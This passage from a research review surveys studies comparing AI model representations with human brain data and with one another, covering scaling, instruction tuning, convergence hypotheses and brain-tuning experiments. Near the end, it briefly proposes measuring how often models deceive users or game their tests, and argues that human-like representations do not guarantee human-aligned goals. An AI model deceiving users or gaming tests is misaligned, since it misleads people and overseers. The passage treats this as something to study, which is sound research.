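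### Size, training and image type in vision

In several vision studies, networks' similarity to the brain rose with scale at first and then levelled off. In *Scaling brain models*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared more than 600 networks using eight brain datasets. Adding training images, parameters or computation increased similarity, and images helped more than parameters, but similarity levelled off in every case. Scores also became more alike across architectures with more training. The most accurate networks had similar scores. Similarly, the largest image classifiers are more accurate than people but don't make more human-like mistakes.

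Fitting the regression to more brain data produced the largest gains. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images with recorded responses, and for most datasets they had not levelled off. A low score can therefore mean that researchers had too little data to find the correspondence.

A correlation across hundreds of existing networks cannot separate the effects of size, training and data. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) varied these factors separately in DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. They compared its activity with fMRI from eight people and MEG from four. They calculated a standard encoding score, a spatial score for whether later layers best predict areas farther from V1, and a temporal score for whether later layers best predict later brain responses.

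Training had the largest effect, roughly tripling the average encoding score of the 7-billion-parameter version. The score reached half its final value after about 2 percent of training. Size mattered much less, with the average correlation across four smaller versions rising from 0.096 at 21 million parameters to 0.107 at 1.1 billion. Wider layers could explain some of that increase, but most of it came in higher areas, such as part of the prefrontal cortex, and an effect of width alone would probably appear in V1 too.

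To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three identical networks on 10 million images each: one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the network trained on everyday photographs scored highest in every region studied, including V1. But the people in the scanner had also looked at everyday photographs, so this network had the advantage of familiar material. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording people's responses to other kinds of images.

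During training, DINOv3 came to match early visual areas quickly and prefrontal areas much later. The areas it matched last also tend to expand most between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. This parallels human development, but the evidence comes from a small number of regions and one family of networks, and all the brain data are from adults.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models that generalize better to new data also match human fMRI better and resemble other models more.

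### Instruction tuning and preference training

After the main training, developers usually train a model in two more stages. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests and suitable answers. Preference training then adjusts it toward answers preferred by people, or by a model used in their place. AI companies use both stages to make models more helpful and better behaved, which raises the question of whether they also make models more brain-like.

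Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, found that instruction tuning raised brain scores by an average of 6.2 percent. To see why, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a set of instructions and answers, then repeated the training without the instructions. Brain scores rose both times, but more with the instructions. Some of the benefit therefore came from extra text and some from learning to follow instructions.

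Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, compared 23 open models with fMRI from five people, using RSA. Some of these models allow a comparison of the two stages. The scores below are correlations for the final layer:

| Model | Main training only | After instruction tuning | After preference training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber, 7 billion parameters | 0.204 | 0.226 | 0.230 |
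| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.267 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.221 | – | 0.241 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.257 | – | 0.276 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.278 | – | 0.294 |

Preference training raised Amber's score by 0.004 and Mistral's by 0.010, both less than the standard deviation of about 0.015 in each score. Another instruction-tuned version of Mistral scored 0.248, lower than the original model.

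Ren and colleagues also suggest that these later training stages matter more than size, because the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored higher than the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. But the two scored almost the same, 0.277 and 0.278, when the researchers used the middle layer instead of the last. The researchers drew 1,000 voxels at random for each person instead of locating the language network, so the scores are only weak evidence about language areas specifically.

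Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models' alignment*, found that instruction tuning did not significantly improve alignment among models of the same size. They compared attention weights, which show how strongly a model connects each word to the others, with people's brain activity and eye movements during reading. Instruction tuning might change what a model represents about a sentence more than how it connects the words, which would explain the different results.

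In Shen and colleagues' data, one tuned version of Llama 3.1 was more brain-like than the original and also did better on benchmarks. A version of Google's Gemma 2 with preference training was less brain-like than the standard model and did worse on benchmarks. Two examples are weak evidence, but brain similarity may follow changes in ability more than changes in values.

### How far the results apply to the models of 2026

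Most of these methods require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers cannot apply them to the strongest commercial models. Ren and colleagues could not test ChatGPT for this reason. The largest language model in the studies above has 72 billion parameters. The most detailed evidence on training comes from AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests of Pythia models. The largest one they tested has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

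Some results are still likely to hold for newer models. The plateau in average brain scores appeared in models of very different sizes and lasted to 4 trillion tokens in SmolLM2, so more training on text alone probably won't raise these scores much. Because newer models are better at predicting text, their surprisal will probably match human reading times even less well. The effects of size and tuning are harder to extrapolate because they are small and depend on the measure.

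It is least clear how alignment changes as models become better at reasoning. Most studies that record brain activity while people solve easy and hard mathematics problems produce one average response for each level of difficulty, but an encoding model needs a response to each problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect activity in the brain's reasoning areas to track a model's knowledge and reasoning more closely than its grammar, but they could not test this with existing data.

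## Whether different AI models converge on the same representations

Studies of alignment with people are limited to the available recordings and judgments. Comparing AI models with one another needs no human data, but it is still relevant to whether models represent things as people do. If networks with different designs, training and kinds of input come to represent things alike, one possible reason is that the world has a structure that any good learner will find. Human brains learn from the same world, so their representations might reflect that structure too.

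### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their objectives, data and kinds of input differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows on a wall. The hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as shadows of the events they depict or describe.

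Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best of them. Networks also tend toward simple solutions over complicated ones that would work equally well, which narrows the options further.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world. The proof concerns contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. When such a network has learned as well as it can, the inner product of its representations of observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

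log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If a dog and a leash each appear in 1 percent of moments and appear together in 0.5 percent, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences, so a network for pictures and a network for sentences learn the same table of similarities.

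Real captions break this assumption because they leave out most of what a photograph shows. Some sentences also describe things that a picture cannot show. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", and accept that two models cannot fully converge if their inputs contain different information.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. To compare vision with language, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. Language models that predicted text better scored higher. The highest score was only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Chance would give about 0.1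 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the result reflects strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment.

They expect the same pressures to apply to brains. From this, López-Cardona and colleagues predict that larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that take several kinds of input should all match brain recordings better. The mixed evidence on size in the previous section gives the first prediction only limited support.

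### Neighbours, distances and global layout

Huh and colleagues did not correct their scores for layer width or for searching for the best layers. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with their shuffling correction. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models, again using 1,024 pictures and captions.

The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. Some relationship may remain at those values, but the corrected CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between the measures when they compared video models with language models, although neighbour agreement rose clearly only with the larger video models.

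The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but do not converge on the distances between those inputs or on the overall layout. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because identical layouts must have the same neighbours, but different layouts can have them too.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances, using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After correction for chance, the score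 generally rose with model capability, as neighbour agreement did. When the researchers also required the distances to match, both trends became flatter, and stricter requirements flattened them further.

The result supports the view that models' representations are more similar in the relations between inputs than in the distances between them. Whether this similarity is global is less clear, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half the tree. Two models could therefore share many links even if their representations are similar only among close neighbours.

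### Larger collections and newer models

Even the surviving agreement on neighbours may be coarser than it seems. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may simply be the other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement holds in larger collections, which contain closer matches. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million.

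In a large collection, the vision model and the language model find different kinds of close match. The vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but two models with the same representation would agree in a collection of any size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a result of how the score is calculated.

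Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable as the collection grew if they always counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours, about the same proportion as ten out of 1,024. They conclude that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement on broad categories.

Short captions could explain the difference, since a language model gets no information about a car's pose if the caption doesn't mention it. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement between vision and language models on CKA, which mostly reflects the few largest differences among inputs, was 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models. On RSA, which uses the full ordering of distances, it was only 51 to 58 percent. Missing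 information therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest seems to come from how the models organise the information they have.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend continued. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict how closely newer, stronger models would align with DINOv2. When they measured capability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line's predictions were less accurate than the newer models' average alignment, because alignment had levelled off. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or simple common sense.

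*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) attributes much of the weakening to poor captions. It compares 21 language models with DINOv3 on several sets of 1,024 pictures and correlates alignment with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and alignment |
|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
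| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

Length alone does not explain the difference, since even very short summaries of good captions preserved the trend (last row). With only 21 models, however, correlations of 0.46 and 0.66 are hard to tell apart. Alignment also correlated with scores on a science test (0.73) but not significantly with scores on mathematics problems, so it may reflect knowledge about the visible world more than general capability.

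The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The November study correlates alignment with capability across models that include some old and weak ones, such as BLOOMZ. This correlation can be strong even if alignment has levelled off among the best models, and Koepke and colleagues tested for that levelling off. The November study's main results also use ten neighbours out of 1,024, so they measure agreement on broad categories and don't explain the drop in larger collections.

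In the November study, separately trained vision and language models scored just over 0.3 with good captions. That is higher than CLIP's score, even though CLIP was trained on captions, but lower than the roughly 0.5 that two models of the same kind reach. A score of 0.3 is therefore not low in practice, but a large difference remains between the representations of vision and language models.

### Similar activity with different reasoning

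Language models all take text as input, so comparing them avoids the problem of captions. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to test whether models with similar representations also reason alike.

Usama and Chang's most surprising result was that randomly initialised models scored higher on similarity to one another than trained models did, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Chance may account for much of the higher figure, because they used standard CKA without the correction. Two unrelated layers of 3,072 units would score about 0.79 on 800 inputs, by the approximation given earlier. But untrained models also scored higher on neighbour overlap, for which chance is below 0.01, with 0.592 against 0.435 for trained models.

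Untrained networks probably agree because they preserve superficial features of the text. Two problems that share words or have the same length will produce similar activity in almost any network of this design. Training may then replace similarity in wording with similarity in meaning, on which models agree less. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that both have learned the structure of the world. The finding is less of a problem for comparisons between vision and language models, because pixels and letters share no superficial features.

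Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the model's activity whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models representing the input similarly and then reasoning differently. However, they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Late layers also prepare the output in each model's own vocabulary, so they could differ even if the models reasoned in the same way.

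Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If convergence came from representing reality well, models should be more alike on the problems they get right. This was the case in mathematics, where similarity was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas questions about science or common sense can be answered in several ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say that it needs a separate test.

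### Directions that drive the output

CKA and neighbour scores describe a model's activity but not its effect on what the model does next. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compare those effects. A language model ends by giving each word in its vocabulary a score. For each word, Murphy and Brostow find the direction in which a small change to an earlier layer's activity would raise that score the most. If the matrix J describes how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, averaged over many contexts, and u is the list of weights that scores the word, the direction is

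v = Jᵀu.

They compared the arrangement of these directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. Debiased CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, and was 0.002 when they shuffled the words. It was 0.64 for the scoring weights u alone, so much of the agreement does not depend on the layers in between. Agreement increased with model size only up to about 1 billion parameters.

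Murphy and Brostow then tested whether one model's directions work in another. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, used it to carry over the direction for a word outside that set, and added the result to the second model's activity. They compared the side effects on other words, since pushing a model toward "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". In late layers, these side effects had a correlation of 0.72 with those from the second model's own direction. The best linear map, which can also stretch and skew, reached 0.78. The rotation therefore achieved 92 percent of the best linear map's correlation, and in this sense the models' representations are approximately rotations of each other.

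The method also works between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only Llama model and rotated it. They then added it to the representation of one half of an image of two dogs in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. In 92 percent of such tests, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half only. Its developers trained it on pictures together with text, so some agreement with language models was to be expected.

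A harder test used 19 image classifiers trained only on ImageNet photographs labeled with category numbers instead of text. Directions from language models raised the correct category's score, but only by 23 percent as much as the classifier's own direction did. For transfer from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20 percent. About two-thirds of the increase was not specific to the correct category, because the scores of closely related categories also rose.

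These findings do not contradict those of Usama and Chang. The directions are averages over many contexts, and they show what a push toward "elephant" would do, but not when a model would produce that push itself. Two models could share the directions for "true" and "false" and still classify different statements as true.

### Shared human data

Murphy and Brostow found no such agreement between language models and DINOv2 or DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. They conclude that the network has to be trained all the way to a meaningful output. But the classifiers' outputs were categories that people chose and named, so the experiment cannot show whether the agreement came from the structure of the world or from the human labels.

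The same doubt applies to nearly all the evidence for convergence, and it matters most when models are compared with people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that vision and language models trained on what it calls disjoint data converge on a common meaning that follows human judgments. One set of data contains pictures and the other contains text, but people produced both, and they photograph and write about many of the same things. Models that learn from these records could come to resemble one another, and people, without having found the only good way to represent the world.

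Huh and colleagues showed that the colours that occur together in photographs and the colour words that occur together in text both produce a layout close to human colour perception. They present this as convergence on real data. But both sources already reflect human vision, because camera makers choose filters to suit human eyes and people named the colours they saw. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, so a camera built for bees would presumably produce a different layout.

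Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of shared data. They trained pairs of small image and language models and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common. In nearly every case, more overlap led to higher CKA. They also gave two models the same images but different labels, so that one might learn to name shapes and the other digits. Similarity rose as the tasks became more alike, and the relationship was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped. Large language models overlap in both data and tasks, since many train on the web archive Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books.

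These experiments show that training models on the same examples makes them more alike, but they do not measure the effect of training data having a common human origin. Even the pairs with no examples in common were usually trained on two halves of one human-made collection. The models were also far smaller than those discussed in the debate about convergence.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study networks trained to give paired inputs similar representations. They prove that an image network and a text network, trained separately, learn the same representation up to a rotation if the image pairs and text pairs link the same underlying scenes with the same frequencies and each network has only one best solution, apart from rotations. Two captions of one scene make a good pair because they share the scene but not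 the wording. Next-word prediction in effect pairs a passage with its own continuation, which also shares its style and vocabulary, so the network uses part of its capacity on features that no image contains.

The practical results fit this account. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text network with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images, using good pairs of examples for the network to treat as alike. It scored 0.184 on Huh and colleagues' benchmark, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. The choice of pairs can therefore matter more than the size of the network.

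The proof also assumes that both networks encounter the same scenes with the same frequency. Web photographs and captions roughly meet this condition because people chose what to record in both. Under the theorem, the networks therefore converge on a representation of the world as sampled in their data, which in this case reflects what people chose to record.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) build a rival explanation on this kind of dependence. In biology, an organism's "umwelt" is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. On their account, systems resemble each other to the extent that their senses, data and goals overlap, and no single best representation exists. They point out that differences between species, between people, and between people and networks are systematic. If every system were approaching one optimum,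 these differences should look more like random error.

Both hypotheses predict that current AI models will resemble people to some degree. Their predictions differ for systems that learn from something other than human records, but there is little evidence about such systems. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Raugel and colleagues, in which training on satellite or microscope images made networks more brain-like, though less so than training on everyday photographs. This would be expected if all natural images share some structure, but people had selected the satellite and microscope images too. A better test would be to train networks on recordings from sensors unlike human eyes, made at times and places nobody had selected, and compare the networks with people on scenes unfamiliar to both.

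## Experiments that change a model's similarity to humans

The evidence on convergence, like most of the evidence before it, comes from comparing existing models. If a network resembles people and also generalizes well, better training data may explain both. Researchers can reduce this problem with an intervention, in which they train one model to be more or less like people and keep everything else as constant as they can. If similarity to people affects behaviour, the model's behaviour should change too.

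An early comparison of existing vision models, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), found that models very similar to people and models very unlike people were both good at learning new categories from a few examples, while models in between did worse. High similarity is therefore not necessary for this kind of learning. The comparison leaves open whether making a particular model more human-like would improve its few-shot learning.

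### Teaching vision models human similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried this with seven vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. *Nature* published the paper in November 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) also posted a summary. The work was motivated by a weakness in vision models, which usually capture the similarity between closely related things, such as two breeds of dog, but capture broad relationships much less systematically. One standard classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

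The obvious remedy is to train a model directly on the human choices in THINGS. In almost every such attempt, however, the model became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example, probably because it overfitted to the 1,854 pictures. The researchers therefore used the human data indirectly:

1. They took SigLIP, a large model that learns to match images with captions, and fitted a linear transformation of its representations to the THINGS choices. This raised its agreement with people from 44 to 62 percent, against a ceiling of 67 percent. They call the adjusted model the teacher.
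2. They grouped the ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's representations. They then drew 10 million trios, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each trio, they calculated how likely the teacher was to judge each of the three pairs the most similar.
4. They trained the other models, called students, to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

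If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the student gives q₁, q₂ and q₃, the student's loss for that trio is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃).

The loss is 0.18 when the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore learns how close a decision is as well as which picture to choose.

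The researchers tested the students against new odd-one-out choices collected from 473 people on three kinds of trio. Coarse trios show one image from each of three categories, fine trios show three images from one category, and boundary trios show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the range of the seven models' agreement with the majority answer. The third column shows results for students that copied a version of SigLIP that had not been adjusted to human choices.

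| Trios | Original models | After copying unadjusted SigLIP | After copying the human-adjusted teacher | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35–57% | 49–59% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 41–63% | 55–60% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | 88–93% | 93–94% | 89% |

The students can outscore people because an individual person often disagrees with the majority. The largest gain was on coarse trios, as the researchers had predicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model from 2025, scored 61 percent on the same trios when asked directly, so training on language had not removed the weakness. The students also became uncertain about the trios that people took longer to answer. On coarse trios, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

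The seven student models also became much more similar to one another. Training on the same source of human judgments can therefore make models converge, which fits the doubts about shared human data in the previous section.

### What the human judgments added

The students also did better on tasks other than similarity judgments. When they learned new categories from one labelled example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. They improved consistently on tests where the training and test images came from different subgroups, such as Dalmatians in one and poodles in the other. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people do not, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The benefits were less consistent on images with added noise or blur and on drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP students became slightly worse.

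However, students that copied unadjusted SigLIP improved nearly as much at learning from one example, so most of the improvement did not come from the human judgments. The human adjustment added a small but statistically significant benefit, with higher accuracy in 80 of 110 comparisons. The choice of trios also mattered, since students that learned from random trios did substantially worse. The evidence that human judgments helped is less direct for the tests with different subgroups. On one of these tests, some students outperformed the teacher.

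The human data still had a clear effect on the representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues picked the 200 pairs of images on which two versions of one student model disagreed most about similarity, and asked 49 people to rate how similar in meaning the images were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the similarities from the human-adjusted student and −0.12 with those from the other. The adjustment therefore made the model clearly more human-like, but only slightly changed how well it learned from one example.

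### Making language models worse at predicting the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (ICLR, 2026), Merlin and Toneva instead trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict words. The models were BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The brain data came from eight people reading *Harry Potter*, whose fMRI recordings Toneva and Wehbe had used earlier, and six people reading 11 stories from a radio programme.

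During training, each model had two outputs, one that predicted words and one that predicted fMRI responses. The researchers trained the second output to predict the responses as accurately as possible, but they reversed the training signal it passed back to the language model. This changed the language model in ways that made the responses harder to predict. They scored the predictions by their squared correlation with the recordings. Without the square, training could have pushed the correlation toward −1, which would still let someone predict the brain response perfectly by flipping the sign.

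This kind of training could damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained a control on the same text with the same reversed signal, but with the fMRI images in random order. The shuffled images no longer matched the text, so the control kept its ability to predict the brain. They compared a model with its control only if the model predicted the brain significantly worse and the two did not differ significantly in predicting words. For BERT on *Harry Potter*, the pairs based on six of the eight readers met both conditions.

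They then used a benchmark of more than 200 language datasets. Each dataset tests whether a small classifier can predict a property of the text, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, from the model's internal activity. A model wins on a dataset only if its advantage is statistically significant over six repeats, so the results show how often one model did better, but not by how much.

Averaged over the three models and two sets of recordings, the controls won significantly more often. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it was not quite significant on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training had reduced the model's ability to predict the brain recordings less. The controls also won more often in each of the five areas of language tested, including syntax and semantics, but none of those averaged differences was significant.

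Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model must be similar to the brain to keep its competence in language, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The classifiers measure what can be read from a model's internal activity, and the training deliberately removed information from that activity. The models still predicted words about as well as their controls, so it is unclear how much worse they became at using language.

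The removed information may also be ordinary. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026), an essay in The Transmitter, describes how text-only language models can predict activity in the auditory cortex, even though they have never processed sound. Words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds, and the models' activity carries information about word length. When Toneva's group removed that information, the prediction disappeared. A model that must remove everything related to real brain responses may therefore lose word length, topic and other basic properties of the text. Its control keeps these properties because the reordered recordings do not match the text.

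### Brain-tuning and reasoning

Brain-tuning trains a model to predict brain recordings more accurately. Toneva prefers recordings from natural activities, such as listening to an audiobook, because they reflect many mental processes at once. She reports that brain-tuned models also predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories. She mainly wants to make models more useful for studying the brain, but Merlin and Toneva also tested whether brain-tuning improves a model's language abilities, including some labeled as reasoning in their benchmark.

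The researchers used the same procedure as before but did not reverse the signal. The brain-tuned models beat the controls in all six combinations of model and recordings. They won significantly more often than the original models, which had no extra training, in four of the six.

The evidence on reasoning was weaker. GPT-2 brain-tuned on the radio stories did significantly better on reasoning than the original model, but across all six combinations the only significant gains over the controls were in syntax and semantics. The benchmark's reasoning tests are also modest, and include detecting negation in a sentence, comparing ages and combining facts. The classifier again predicts the answer from the model's activity, so better results do not show that the model can solve a problem in several steps, as current reasoning models do.

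Neither comparison isolates the effect of the brain data. The brain-tuned models had trained on the stories as well as the brain data, while the original models had trained on neither. The controls had also trained on the stories, but with a reversed signal that may have harmed them. The missing comparison is with a model trained in the same way to predict fMRI images in random order.

### Shuffled brain data in a small study

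*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) included that kind of comparison but used a different method. Rahbar fine-tuned three Pythia models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the 627 sentences of the passages dataset. He used the usual word-prediction loss and a second loss of 1 − CKA, measured between the model's activity and the fMRI responses, which he compressed to 128 dimensions.

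Four versions of each model started from the same weights and saw the sentences in the same order. One had only the word-prediction loss. The others also had the CKA loss, with real brain data, brain data shuffled across sentences, or random noise. These are the results for the smallest model, averaged over 20 training runs:

| Training target | CKA with the real fMRI data | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
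| None | 0.10 | 74.1% |
| Real brain data | 0.34 | 74.5% |
| Shuffled brain data | 0.31 | 74.2% |
| Random noise | 0.31 | 73.6% |

The grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, like AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests. Training on real brain data did not significantly improve scores on it at any model size. For the smallest model, Rahbar calculates that the true effect is probably between a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 1.4.

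CKA rose from 0.10 to 0.34, but the real data added only 0.03 over the shuffled data, compared with 0.07 and 0.06 for the larger models. All three differences are reliably above zero, so the models did learn something from the match between sentences and brain responses. Without the shuffled-data comparison in the last two rows of the table, the increase to 0.34 would look like a large gain in similarity to the brain, since two halves of the human data reach only 0.54 with each other.

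Part of the problem is CKA itself. The shuffled fMRI data had a CKA of 0.204 with the real data before any model was involved. This equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of sentences (128/627), which agrees with the chance formula given earlier. Rahbar found the same pattern with 32, 64 and 256 dimensions.

The training procedure probably contributed too. It calculated CKA on only 16 sentences at a time, and 16 random points in 128 dimensions lie almost equally far apart. A model could therefore lower the loss by spreading its sentences out more evenly, whatever the target. Rahbar did not test this explanation. If it is correct, debiased CKA or larger batches might have helped the models learn more from the real brain data, and the grammar result would be weak evidence about what such data could do.

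This is a small study by one independent researcher, using one brain dataset. He measured CKA on the same sentences he used for training, so the scores do not show whether the similarity extends to new sentences. Fine-tuning on so little text also made all the models 3 to 6 points worse at grammar, which is more than any benefit the brain data could plausibly have had.

These results are compatible with the harm that Merlin and Toneva found, because removing information that a model needs can damage it even if adding information it already has does nothing. The results do conflict on brain-tuning, where Merlin and Toneva report gains and Rahbar finds none. The studies used different recordings, losses and tests, so the missing shuffled control is only one possible reason for the conflict.

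### Separating human-like structure from extra training

An improvement after training on human data can come from the additional text or images, from the training method, or from the human data itself. How far an experiment separates these depends on what the two models have in common:

| Comparison | Shared by both models | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Students of the adjusted and unadjusted SigLIP | Photographs, training method | Human choices |
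| Reversed training with real or reordered fMRI | Text, training method | Any information about the text that also predicts the recordings |
| Brain-tuned and original model | Starting weights | Brain data or extra training |
| CKA training with real or shuffled fMRI | Text, training method | The match between sentences and recordings |

Shuffling is a strong control, but it also removes the recordings' relationship to the length, position and topic of the text. Any signal that varies with the text might therefore give the same benefit over shuffled data. To show that the benefit depends on brain data, researchers would need to compare against a signal that varies with the text equally well but doesn't come from a brain. The activity of the English-to-German translation system that Antonello and Huth used would be one candidate. If training a model to predict that activity helped just as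 much, the benefit would not depend on brain data.

### Goals and safety

Merlin and Toneva mention a proposal by Mineault and colleagues (2024) that brain-aligned language models may be safer and more trustworthy. None of the three sets of experiments tested this proposal. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured similarity judgments and image classification, Merlin and Toneva measured linguistic information, and Rahbar measured grammar. Greater robustness to unusual photographs helps safety in a broad sense, but it does not show what a system will try to do.

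Researchers could use the same designs to address the question by training one model on real human data and another on shuffled data, then comparing how often each deceives users or games its tests. The language models would have to be much larger than those in these experiments, which have at most 1.4 billion parameters and can do little that would reveal a goal.

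## Why similar representations need not mean similar goals

Making a model's representations more like people's need not change its goals. A goal depends on how a system uses its representations, and two systems can use the same representations in opposite ways.

Telephone fraud is an everyday example of people having similar representations but different goals. To persuade someone to transfer money, a fraudster needs roughly the victim's concepts of a bank, an emergency and a trustworthy caller, and a closer match makes the call more convincing. Rival bidders at an auction also agree about what is for sale but disagree about who should get it.

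### Same features, opposite scores

Let φ(x) be the list of features with which an agent represents an outcome x. Suppose the agent scores each outcome with a linear readout, w·φ(x), where w is its list of weights, and prefers outcomes with higher scores. A second agent with the same features but weights −w gives each outcome the negative of the first agent's score, so it ranks them in the opposite order.

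A fraud victim and the fraudster might judge the outcome by the same two features, the victim's loss in thousands of pounds and whether the police catch the fraudster (1 or 0). The victim weights them −1 and 2, and the fraudster weights them 1 and −2.

| Outcome | Features | Victim's score | Fraudster's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim pays | 3, 0 | −3 | 3 |
| The victim hangs up | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
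| The police catch the fraudster | 0, 1 | 2 | −2 |

The distances between outcomes are the same for both agents: 3.0 between paying and hanging up, 3.2 between paying and the arrest, and 1.0 between hanging up and the arrest. RSA, CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score are therefore all 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. Adding more outcomes or using a better similarity measure would not distinguish the agents, because they have the same φ.

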